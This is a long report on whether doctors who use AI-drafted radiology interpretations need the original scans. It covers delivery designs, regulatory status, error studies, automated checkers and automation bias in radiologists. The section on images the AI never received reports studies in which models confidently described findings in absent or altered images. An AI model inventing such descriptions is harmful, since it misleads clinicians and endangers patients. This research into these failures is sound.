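# Whether clinicians need access to the underlying images when they use AI diagnostic interpretations

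## How an AI interpretation reaches a doctor

Radiology is the diagnosis of disease from images of the inside of the body, using X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans, which build cross-sections out of many X-ray exposures, magnetic resonance scans and ultrasound. For most of its history, one doctor has looked at the images and dictated a report, and another doctor has acted on the report. The software that has long helped radiologists mostly searches for a single condition and highlights a spot for them to examine and write up. Newer programs, built on models that handle images and language together, process the whole image and write much of the report. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes this change as a challenge to the usual ways of testing and regulating such tools.

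An AI interpretation is the software's output, whether that is a paragraph, a score, or a box drawn on the picture. The source images are the files behind it, meaning the original scan at full quality and any earlier scans of the same patient. Hospital computers send text and images separately, so a designer can give a doctor one without the other. This raises the question of whether a doctor who relies on an AI interpretation must also be able to see the source images. The question also arises outside radiology, especially in eye screening, where software grades photographs of the retina for diabetic damage.

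"A doctor" can mean either of two people, and the difference matters throughout. The reading doctor, usually a radiologist, interprets the images and signs the report. The treating clinician ordered the scan and decides what to do for the patient. They work in different rooms, use different screens and have different training.

### One chest X-ray, from the scanner to the bedside

Suppose a patient comes into an emergency department short of breath, and the emergency doctor (the treating clinician) orders a chest X-ray. A radiographer positions the patient, takes the X-ray and checks on the machine's console that the image is sharp and shows both lungs. At this point, the radiographer may be the only person who has seen the image.

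The machine then sends the file to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays medical images. Anyone with the right login can then open the X-ray. The reading doctor views it on a high-resolution monitor, alongside the patient's earlier films. The emergency doctor can usually open it too, often on an ordinary screen through a viewer in the electronic health record. A family doctor outside the hospital may have no login. These arrangements vary by hospital, and they matter as much as any feature of the AI in determining who can check its interpretation against the image.

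A copy of the file also goes to the AI system, which may run on a server far from the hospital. This step is short, and no person looks at the image during it. Aidoc, which sells imaging AI to hospitals, reported a mean time to notification of 49.9 seconds for one of its CT tools, according to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), a copy of the tool's US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance file. That tool raises alerts and does not write reports, but the figure gives an idea of how quickly AI can process a scan. An AI interpretation can exist before any doctor has opened the scan.

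If the AI writes draft reports, the reading doctor opens the X-ray in PACS and finds a draft already waiting. Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the draft-report company Cognita, told Palmer that the job then changes from dictating the full report to checking, editing and reviewing statements. The doctor has access to the source images throughout, but the software doesn't guarantee that the doctor studies them as closely as before.

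Once the reading doctor signs the report, it goes into the patient's record, where the treating clinician reads it. Some clinicians also open the images. The patient may have read the report by then. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients view nearly half of reports before the ordering doctor does. Each step after the signature therefore adds readers of the report but probably not viewers of the images.

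### Four ways to deliver it

The simplest design is text-only delivery, in which the recipient gets the AI interpretation without the source images. No marketed product seems to work this way for a doctor who still has to check the interpretation. But the same situation arises unintentionally whenever a report with AI-written text reaches a clinician who has no login to the image archive (PACS). That clinician can notice that the report contradicts itself or doesn't fit the patient, and can call the radiologist, but can't compare the report with the scan.

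The next step up is text with selected or marked images, as with the Aidoc CT tool. It searches scans of the chest and abdomen for four problems: air around the lung (pneumothorax), fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder. When it suspects one, it sends a notification with a preview image for each finding. According to the clearance file that Innolitics reproduces, the preview is compressed, low-quality, unmarked and "for informational purposes only", and the clinician who gets the alert remains responsible for viewing the full images. The tool runs in parallel with the normal reading and doesn't remove any scan from the radiologist's queue.

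Aidoc has a similar tool for chest X-rays, which checks the position of a breathing tube. According to Innolitics, it sends an alert if the tip is more than 5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, less than 2 cm above it, or below it. This alert also includes a low-quality preview, and the clinician opens the original image in PACS. Because a frontal chest X-ray is a single picture, the preview shows nearly all of it, though in poor quality. A CT scan has hundreds of slices, and its preview shows only the slice the algorithm picked, so the clinician can't use it to find anything the algorithm missed on the others.

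An AI interpretation can also reach the doctor as marks on the full image. In September 2026, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that detects suspected abnormalities and marks their locations on the X-ray (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The radiologist still writes the report.

Developers of draft-report systems mostly describe a design that delivers the AI's text together with the full study. Northwestern Medicine, a health system in Chicago, has used such a system since 2024. It reviews an entire X-ray or CT scan and drafts a report that Northwestern describes as about 95% complete, which a radiologist then checks. Northwestern's own comparison found an average efficiency gain of 15.5%. *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* (Chen and Deng, 2026) reports that Samir Abboud, Northwestern's chief of emergency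 radiology, used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and now needs about 45. These times don't show how much of the roughly 30 seconds saved came from less typing and how much from less time looking at the images.

The "full study" should include the patient's earlier scans. Harrison.ai, another developer, says in its announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its system analyses the current image together with relevant prior images, the patient's history and previous reports. If a draft from such a system describes a nodule as unchanged since last year, a doctor who has only today's X-ray cannot confirm that.

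In autonomous reading, the AI interpretation takes effect without requiring a doctor to interpret the images. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the example of Vara, a company whose European certification of September 2026 covers breast-screening reports on normal exams with no direct radiologist review. This design can overlap with the others, since an autonomous result may arrive as a sentence alone or with the whole scan attached.

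### Two doctors, two questions

In arguments about image access, one side is often thinking of the doctor who reads the images and the other of the clinician who treats the patient.

By signing a radiology report, the reading doctor assures everyone who relies on it that a qualified person interpreted the images. A doctor who had only the AI's text could vouch for little beyond the report's grammar and plausibility. Developers seem to accept this. A company spokesperson told the trade outlet MedTech Dive that a radiologist must sign every report generated by Aidoc's drafting product, First Read, and Harrison.ai promises that a radiologist will review, edit and approve each of its reports. Few people propose withholding the images from the doctor who signs. The dispute about reading doctors is over whether a signature is necessary at all, and whether a hurried radiologist given a fluent draft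 really uses the images.

How much the treating clinician needs the images depends on whether another doctor has already read them. Treating clinicians ordinarily rely on that doctor's report, just as they rely on a blood count without looking through the microscope. Without the images, they lose a second check and some context, but the reading doctor has still checked the scan. If no doctor reads the scan, or the AI text reaches the ward before one does, the treating clinician is the only person who could catch a mistake. A hospital can therefore give every radiologist full access and still leave its emergency doctors acting on text that nobody has compared with the image. A policy that requires "clinician access to images" does not prevent this unless it specifies which clinicians.

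One view is that no one should rely on an interpretation that nobody can check. Draft-writing models do make errors that are hard to spot from the text alone. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology professor who has evaluated more than ten of them, told Palmer that they are weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they can still hallucinate. Hong also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check should have overruled it. The opposing view is that the value of a check depends on who does it. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, some of the clinician's corrections will be mistakes. Every check also takes time, and the clinician is blamed for any errors that get through. Checking can slow down even experts. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News'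 *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because radiologists have to track down each detection and decide whether it is true. But Langlotz was talking about alerts and radiologists, so his remark doesn't show that an emergency doctor is better off without the images. Deciding whether checks help or do harm requires evidence about particular readers and tasks.

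### Where draft reports stand

In the United States, draft-report products are still experimental. Three companies have announced that the FDA granted their products a breakthrough device designation. Cognita was the first, in March 2026, followed by Aidoc in June with First Read and Harrison.ai in late November. Stanford researchers founded Cognita, and Radiology Partners, a large practice, bought it in late 2025. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that makes a full initial assessment of a chest X-ray and writes a report for radiologists to review and finalize.

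Breakthrough designation gives a company priority in review and more frequent contact with the FDA, but it is not approval. To qualify, a device must show promise of treating or diagnosing a life-threatening or debilitating condition more effectively. The company must still show that the device works before selling it. Through the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and 185 marketing authorizations for devices in the program, or about 15%. Many of the devices are recent and still in development, so the rest have not necessarily failed. By 30 June 2026, the number of designations had risen to 1,320, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. In *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises clients that a designation does not necessarily indicate future authorization.

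The designation can also cover less than the product does. Aidoc (2026) states in a footnote to its announcement that First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, but the company told MedTech Dive that it expects the software to draft text on more than 100. Testing at that scale is an unsolved problem. Developers have usually validated imaging AI one finding at a time, and Blankemeier told Palmer that doing so for every possible statement in a draft report "would be infeasible". Location, severity and change since the last scan also need testing. The FDA had not set out a framework for generative AI when Aidoc made its announcement.

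None of the three products appears to have gained authorization since. Harrison.ai's November announcement describes its device as for investigational use only. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (4 December 2026) still calls First Read investigational, while reporting Aidoc's finding that radiologists made fewer important errors with it. No announcement of an authorization for Cognita has surfaced. In 2026 the FDA did clear Aidoc's CT triage software, which has the same underlying architecture as First Read, and a DeepHealth product that also runs on a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), but those clearances cover flagging and localizing, not writing the report.

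Radiology practices already use these experimental tools on real patients' scans, in research studies approved by an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people. In June, Palmer found such studies at Radiology Partners practices and among Aidoc's customers.

One planned study is directly relevant to treating clinicians. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, told Palmer that it would begin trialing First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within about a month. Barry Stein, a radiologist and Hartford's chief clinical innovation officer, said it chose those departments because they have the "clinicians that are probably the most comfortable looking at X-rays already". Hartford already had experience with Aidoc's software. A January 2025 announcement, PR Newswire's *Hartford HealthCare and Aidoc Partner to Transform Patient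 Care with Enterprise AI*, describes a system that could alert the care team to possible injuries on a CT scan after a car accident. Unlike a draft report, such an alert prompts a doctor to look at the scan without offering an interpretation of it.

As of early December 2026, no public account confirms that the trial has begun or describes what clinicians see on their screens. Stein's remark suggests that emergency and intensive care doctors would have the X-ray next to the draft, since comfort with X-rays would hardly matter to someone who received only text. Aidoc requires a radiologist to sign every report, which is consistent with this if the emergency doctor gets the draft before it is signed. Until the radiologist signs, which could take a long time at night, the emergency doctor would be doing the reading doctor's job of checking the draft. Alternatively, only radiologists may see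 the drafts, and the emergency department may just get its signed reports sooner. The trial would then show very little about whether treating clinicians need the images.

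## Which errors show in the text and which need the image

An emergency doctor who receives an unsigned AI draft at night, without the X-ray, can still catch errors that show in the wording or conflict with the patient's history. Other errors appear in sentences that read well, and the doctor usually needs to see the X-ray to find them.

### One short report with seven errors

An invented chest X-ray report concerns a 68-year-old woman who has a fever, is on a ventilator and has never had heart surgery.

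> Findings: Dense shadowing in the lower right lung. Small amount of fluid around the left lung. Wires in the breastbone from earlier heart surgery. A 6 mm nodule in the upper left lung. The feeding tube ends in the stomach. The tip of the breathing tube lies 4 cm above the point where the windpipe divides.
>
> Conclusion: Pneumonia in the lower left lung. No fluid around either lung.

| Error | The truth | What a reader needs to notice it |
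|---|---|---|
| Left-right mismatch: shadowing on the right, pneumonia on the left | The pneumonia is on the right | The text |
| Contradiction: fluid in the findings, none in the conclusion | There is a little fluid on the left | The text |
| Conflict with the history: wires from heart surgery | She has never had heart surgery | The text and the patient's history |
| Fabricated finding: a 6 mm nodule | There is no nodule | The image |
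| Wrong location: feeding tube in the stomach | The tube ends in the right lung | The image |
| Wrong measurement: breathing tube 4 cm above the division | The distance is 1 cm | The image |
| Omission: no mention of air around the right lung | There is a small pneumothorax | The image |

The 4 cm figure is reassuring because it falls within the range that Aidoc's tube-checking tool does not flag, but the true distance would trigger an alert. Bedside checks can catch a few such errors without the X-ray. For example, a nurse who tests fluid drawn from the feeding tube may discover that the tube isn't in the stomach. But nothing in the report would prompt anyone to look for the pneumothorax.

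A reader may be able to find an error in the text but not correct it from the text alone. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a newborn's brain ultrasound. The findings place a calcified vessel in the right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, but the conclusion places it in the left. A careful reader can spot the mismatch but needs the images, or perhaps an earlier report, to tell which side is correct.

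Whether an error shows in the text also depends on how much detail the report contains. In another of their examples, the report places the tip of a catheter 3 cm below the point where the windpipe divides, and then in the vein that drains the lower body. That vein doesn't reach so high, so a reader who knows the anatomy can tell from the text that one of the locations is wrong. If the report had left out the distance, the reader would have needed the image to catch the error.

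The treating clinician, however, may be better able than the radiologist to notice the error about the surgical wires, because a doctor who has examined the woman knows that she has no scar. The AI may have fabricated the wires, or it may have analyzed another patient's X-ray, in which case the rest of the report is worthless too.

### How often these errors occur

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared AI reports with radiologists' reports on the same chest X-rays. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, trained their model, MAIRA-X, on 2.4 million Mayo studies. Nine radiologists reviewed both reports for 600 X-ray studies, with three reviewers for each study. The researchers analyzed the 561 studies that had complete reviews. The reviewers saw the images, including earlier ones,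 but did not know which report came from the AI.

The study counts an omission when a whole sentence is missing from the report, and a sentence error when an existing sentence needs to be changed. Sentence errors therefore include fabricated findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. A critical error is one that may affect the patient's care or that the radiologist would need to tell the clinician about, such as an important missed finding or a misplaced tube.

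| Share of reports | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sentence error | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Critical error confirmed by senior radiologists | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| No changes needed | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The AI came close to the radiologists on sentence errors, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its clearest disadvantage was in omissions, which a reader of the text is least likely to notice. One published example describes a pneumothorax that had shrunk after doctors inserted a drain. A reviewer added that the edge of the heart looked slightly flattened, which the original wording did not suggest. The flattening raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart.

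These rates depend heavily on the reviewer. For more than 80% of the sentence errors and omissions, only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem, in AI and human reports alike. Sharma and colleagues therefore asked the three most senior radiologists to reconsider every supposed critical error. The rates fell for both AI and human reports, but the gap between them remained. Half of the 600 studies came from a set chosen because the patients had lines or tubes, which make X-rays harder to report, and all the evaluation cases came from a single Mayo site, so the rates are likely to differ at other hospitals.

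Most human errors in radiology have long been the kind that can't be detected from the report's text alone. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an average error rate of 3–5% in radiologists' daily work and about 30% when researchers re-examine old scans. In 60–80% of errors, the radiologist failed to see something that was visible in retrospect. Brady also reproduces Kim and Mansfield's tally of 1,269 errors discussed at a US Army hospital's case conferences. Three categories, which together account for 71% of those errors, describe visible abnormalities missing from the report: simple misses (42%), further findings missed after the first one (22%), and abnormalities at the edge of the scan or outside the area of interest (7%). Conference cases aren't a random sample, but proofreading is unlikely to catch most radiology errors.

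### What software can find in the text

Proofreading nevertheless takes few resources, and language models can do it automatically. Kim and colleagues tested a three-pass system on 1,000 real reports, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. In the first pass, a small model extracts only the findings and conclusion. A stronger model, instructed to list only errors "identifiable without images", then lists possible ones, such as conflicting sides or measurements. In the third pass, the same model re-examines each candidate and keeps it only if every trained radiologist would agree that it is an error. A person reviews what remains.

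The third pass is meant to remove false alarms. One report described no masses in the pelvis but cancer deposits in the pelvic bones. Simpler versions of the system flagged this as a contradiction, although the first statement refers to the pelvic cavity and the second to the bone around it. The three-pass version correctly did not flag it. Compared with a single prompt, the three-pass version reduced the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88 and found 14 real errors instead of 12.

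So 74 of the 88 alarms were still false, at least by the study's strict standard, which counted as false any suspicion that needed the image to confirm it. The reviewers read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the software missed. Still, 14 errors in 1,000 reports is low compared with the error rates radiologists found at Mayo when they had the images, though the datasets and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison.

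The system also doesn't check the report against the patient's history, which a clinician can do with text alone. It discards the history at the start, and under the last prompt a conflict with the history doesn't count as an error. The designers chose this because the single-prompt version raised false alarms when it compared the header with the rest of the report, but it means the system would never catch the surgical wires.

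A stricter approach replaces the language model's judgment with formal logic. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) translates the findings into logical statements and uses a solver to test each diagnosis against them and a base of medical knowledge. The solver can establish that a diagnosis follows from the findings, lacks support, or is missing even though the findings imply it. The guarantee covers only the reasoning, so if the findings describe a nodule that doesn't exist, a recommendation to follow it up still passes.

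Text checks have a similar weakness when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, assemble records from several documents. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six agents on simulated jobs such as preparing the radiology part of a cancer conference. It compared three setups: basic permissions, added rules that checked whether the cited report existed and was current, and those rules plus a language model that compared each entry with its sources. Serious errors occurred in 19.4% of runs with basic permissions, 16.7% with the rules, and 13.2% with the rules and the language model. About two-thirds of the blocked actions had been correct.

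None of these checks used images. In one scenario, a transfer letter placed a pneumothorax on the wrong side, while the department's report gave the correct side. Agents usually opened the misleading document whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so the problem was mostly in how they judged it. A more powerful checker, tried with two of the agents, did not reduce errors further. When two documents disagree about a side, more careful reading may show which is more trustworthy, but the scan is the primary evidence.

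### Checks that use the image

Software can recover some of the missing evidence by running a separate image classifier, a program that scores how likely an X-ray is to show each of a fixed list of abnormalities. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker called RAD-LINTER that works this way. Its classifier scores nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. A high score for fluid around the lung counts as a possible omission if the report doesn't mention fluid, and a low score for a finding that the report lists as present counts as a contradiction.

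The researchers designed the test so that neither the report nor the scores would be enough alone. They took two reports that disagreed about one finding, and two sets of scores from other patients, one high and one low for that finding. Pairing each report with each set of scores gives two matches and two mismatches. A checker given only the report must give the same answer for both sets of scores, so it is right half the time. RAD-LINTER got 98.5% of the pairs right, against 80.5% for a keyword-search program using the same scores. On omissions the two did about equally well, at 97.4% and 98.2%. The language model's advantage was in interpreting wording such as "possible effusion".

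The image scores thus make it possible to detect omissions, which proofreading alone cannot do. But the 98.5% measures agreement with answers taken from the classifier's scores, not how often the checker catches real mistakes. When the classifier is wrong about the patient, a checker that agrees with it is still marked correct. The main test also contained no pneumothorax cases. And because the nine scores don't include positions or distances, the checker would miss the misplaced feeding tube and the 1 cm gap in the invented report.

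In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) describe a system that goes further and rewrites the report. It breaks an AI report into separate claims, checks each against a classifier's output, and deletes those without support. The researchers tested it on 4,145 chest X-rays with reports from MedGemma-4B, a small open model that often invents findings. The share of reported labels that were correct rose from 19.2% to 46.8% across all categories, and from 8.5% to 34.9% for pneumothorax.

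Many true findings disappeared along with the false ones. Of the 101 cases of pneumothorax, the original reports mentioned about 32 and the corrected ones about 15. For fluid around the lungs, the number fell from about 196 to 99 out of 444. Losing true findings to remove false ones is bad for a clinician who has only the text. The clinician can question a fabricated finding, and the patient may get a second scan that disproves it, but an omission leaves nothing to question.

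### Descriptions of images that the AI never received

All of this assumes that the AI used the patient's image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by asking leading models about images without supplying any. A typical question was which type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. If an upload fails between the scanner and the AI, the AI could write a plausible report without having received an image.

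Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On a held-out part of the test, it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average and wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the real ones. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions. Some tests depend more on the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a 2025 study, removed the images from two sets of medical journal cases and found that scores dropped sharply on one and stayed fairly stable on the other. Good exam results, like fluent prose, are therefore weak evidence that a model used the images.

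Newer models do much better when the scan is missing entirely. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, gave nine current commercial models a plain gray picture in place of a scan. None reported the finding, and all asked for a better image, though it probably helped that the instructions offered that option. But when the researchers digitally replaced a lesion with ordinary-looking tissue, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of the edited images.

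Some of those answers may have been right, because lesions are hard to erase cleanly. Two specialists examined 36 of the edited images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the models reported the finding 43% of the time. The question alone can't explain this, since the same models reported nothing on the gray picture. They may have been responding to something left in the edited image, such as the surrounding tissue, an instrument, a remnant of the lesion or a trace of the editing.

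Swapping whole X-rays produces a similar result. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems by asking whether a given finding was present, then replacing the X-ray with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems clearly used the image, yet they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap had made them wrong. Another system answered yes to every question. On 200 of the cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

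For a hospital, the most worrying case is a real X-ray from the wrong patient. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that stopped a model from answering questions about blank images. The remaining failures involved genuine images of the right kind that didn't belong with the question. Nothing in the resulting text shows the mismatch. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored the image it received, so researchers have to compare answers with and without the image. These experiments mostly used short questions and general or open models, not the draft-report products that companies are taking to the FDA, which may do better. A doctor with the X-ray open can at least compare it with the description.

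### Whether a second AI could do the looking

If doctors look at the image to catch errors that don't show in the text, another AI with access to the image might do this instead. Guo and colleagues put the time at about nine seconds and the cost at less than one cent per report. The AI could also check every scan at any hour, including those sent to clinicians who have no login to the image archive.

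How much such a checker helps depends on how often it misses what the first AI missed. Suppose the first AI leaves something out of 127 reports in 1,000, roughly the MAIRA-X rate, and the second misses 20% of abnormalities overall. If the two fail independently, about 25 of the omissions go undetected. If the same cases are hard for both, and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, about 102 go undetected. The checker's average accuracy is the same in both scenarios, so a hospital can't use it to tell which one applies.

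The available evidence suggests that models share errors. Gurram and colleagues also showed their nine models 288 unedited images labeled as free of the lesion. On average, the models reported a finding on about 23% of these. If their errors were independent, at least seven of the nine should have agreed on a false finding in fewer than one image, but they did so in 26. Some of the 26 may be mislabeled images that the models read correctly. The nine models also come from only three companies, but a hospital buying a second AI would often choose among the same few suppliers.

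*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It compared the outputs of two separately built models with the reference labels for X-rays from three sources. At one source, PadChest, both models' outputs contradicted essentially every label that marked a finding as present. One of the models, MedGemma, reported no findings in 21,862 judgments. The other model's outputs had matched the labels fairly closely on X-rays from a different institution. Some findings had only a few positive cases, and a failure this complete suggests a mismatch with the PadChest collection more than difficult X-rays. Checking one model against the other there would not have revealed the failure, because both left out the same labeled findings.

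Developers can change which errors a checker makes by changing its training. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of images with and without the lesion, and it reported a lesion in only 1 of the 20 images from which one had been convincingly erased. In a later test, the same model answered "absent" for all 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax, because its training had included almost none. After developers added such X-rays to the training, it identified 53 of 100. Software can also compare a model's answers with and without the image before releasing them. Asadi and colleagues report that this eliminated invented descriptions in a set of heart-imaging models without reducing accuracy. This comparison addresses cases where the image was never uploaded, but not lesions that every model overlooks.

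Doctors miss things too, so there is a good case for using a second AI as an extra check. The case for using it to replace the doctor's own look at the image is much weaker, because none of these studies shows a checker catching real report errors reliably enough, and a checker creates disagreements that somebody has to settle. Cheng and colleagues say that either the report or the classifier may be wrong, and that a clinician must review each flag. A doctor with the X-ray on the screen can use a flag as a hint about where to look, but a doctor who has only the text is left with two conflicting interpretations and has to call someone who can open the scan.

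## How well radiologists catch AI errors with the image in front of them

A radiologist who has both the scan and the AI's text can in principle catch all seven errors in the invented chest X-ray report. In experiments, success rates vary widely. Some experts have kept their judgments unchanged when the AI reported false findings, while less experienced readers have misread most of the cases that the AI got wrong.

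### How a wrong answer gets past someone who can see the image

Suppose the draft contains only one of those errors, the missing pneumothorax. A radiologist who starts from a blank template works through the X-ray region by region and has to decide at some point whether the edge of the right lung looks normal. A radiologist who starts from the draft already has a report implying that it does. They look for the pneumonia the draft mentions low in the right lung and see it, then find the breathing tube where the draft puts it. Each confirmed statement makes the draft more believable, but none directs the radiologist to the edge of the right lung. A faint line there might have prompted a second look on a fresh read, but it is easier to dismiss when the draft has matched the image at every point so far.

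A fabricated finding gets past the radiologist in a different way. The draft gives the location, so the radiologist looks in the right place but misjudges what is there. Ribs and blood vessels cross in many places on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist who expects a 6 mm nodule can mistake one of those crossings for it.

Both are forms of automation bias. This bias seems to increase as checking becomes more complex, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a study of AI agents that also reviews the research on people. If so, automation bias is a greater risk with a CT scan of hundreds of slices than with a single X-ray.

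An experiment without AI gives some support to the idea that attention narrows. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes how 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, not knowing that the researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. The paper concludes that software which marks every abnormality could point out what a preoccupied radiologist overlooks, although that depends on the software marking the right things.

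Eye-tracking studies have found that AI can narrow or widen a reader's search of an image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a multicenter mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast, but were more accurate. In Matsumoto's own study, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which had a single nodule or mass, once with boxes around suspected lesions and once without. When a box was correct, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. Their gaze also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. However, the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may have come from getting used to the setup.

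One of the three radiologists behaved much as the theory of automation bias predicts. Twelve X-rays had a lesion but no box anywhere. This radiologist got 8 of them right in the session without boxes, but only 2 in the session with boxes, when the absence of a box suggested that the lungs were clear. The other two got slightly more of these cases right in the session with boxes. The radiologist who did worse also adopted the software's answer in about 95% of all cases and was the fastest. Their median time on correctly marked X-rays was about 5 seconds, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. Twelve images and three people are too few to say how common such readers are. But a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have missed this one, whose accuracy on correctly marked lesions rose to 99%.

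### The mammography experiment of 2023

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, which predates the current draft-report systems. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed and the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

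*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists had the mammogram on the screen. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the team had expected an effect on inexperienced readers but was surprised to see it in highly experienced ones.

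Part of the drop probably reflects help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones, because the table compares images that had correct suggestions with images that had wrong ones, not the same images with and without AI. The AI was also wrong on 12 of 40 images, a high error rate for a product, and its first ten suggestions were correct, which encouraged readers to trust it. The review concludes that the figures do not transfer directly to practice. They are good evidence that a wrong answer can mislead radiologists even when they have the image, but they are a poor guide to how many patients this affects.

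Researchers also score automation bias in a way that can exaggerate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI. To distinguish those mistakes from automation bias, researchers need each reader's unaided answer to the same case.

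*Source-Dependent Deference* reviews earlier work in which wrong prompts from detection software older than modern AI also caused readers to miss cancers they had found without it. Across whole screening populations, accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment, all the advice came from people, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors' answers worse under either label.

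### Newer experiments

More recent studies have used real software and compared each reader's results under different conditions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The AI had placed at least one false mark on ten of the scans. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

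The false marks strongly affected beginners, who were certain that the vessel had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments without AI but only 7 with it. They also recommended follow-up magnetic resonance scans 21 times with AI and 9 times without. Board-certified radiologists without a neuroradiology certificate were certain there was no aneurysm 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists were certain 19 times in both conditions. They did better than the very experienced readers in Cologne, but a false mark on a blood vessel may be easier to dismiss than a wrong rating of a whole mammogram.

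The same tool raised the beginners' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. For them, the AI replaced missed aneurysms with unnecessary follow-up, a trade many hospitals would accept. The study provides little evidence about omissions, because the researchers chose scans for the AI's true and false marks rather than for aneurysms it missed. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, so they weren't very concerned about omissions. That belief would make an omission hard to catch. Some readers also said that having the AI results encourages complacency.

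In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues in Aachen studied a task closer to editing a draft. Six residents and two medical students reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in each of three ways: in free text, on a blank form with fixed headings, and on the same form prefilled with the AI's answers. The researchers scored each report by its agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The readers scored 0.58 in free text, 0.60 on the blank form and 0.71 on the prefilled one.

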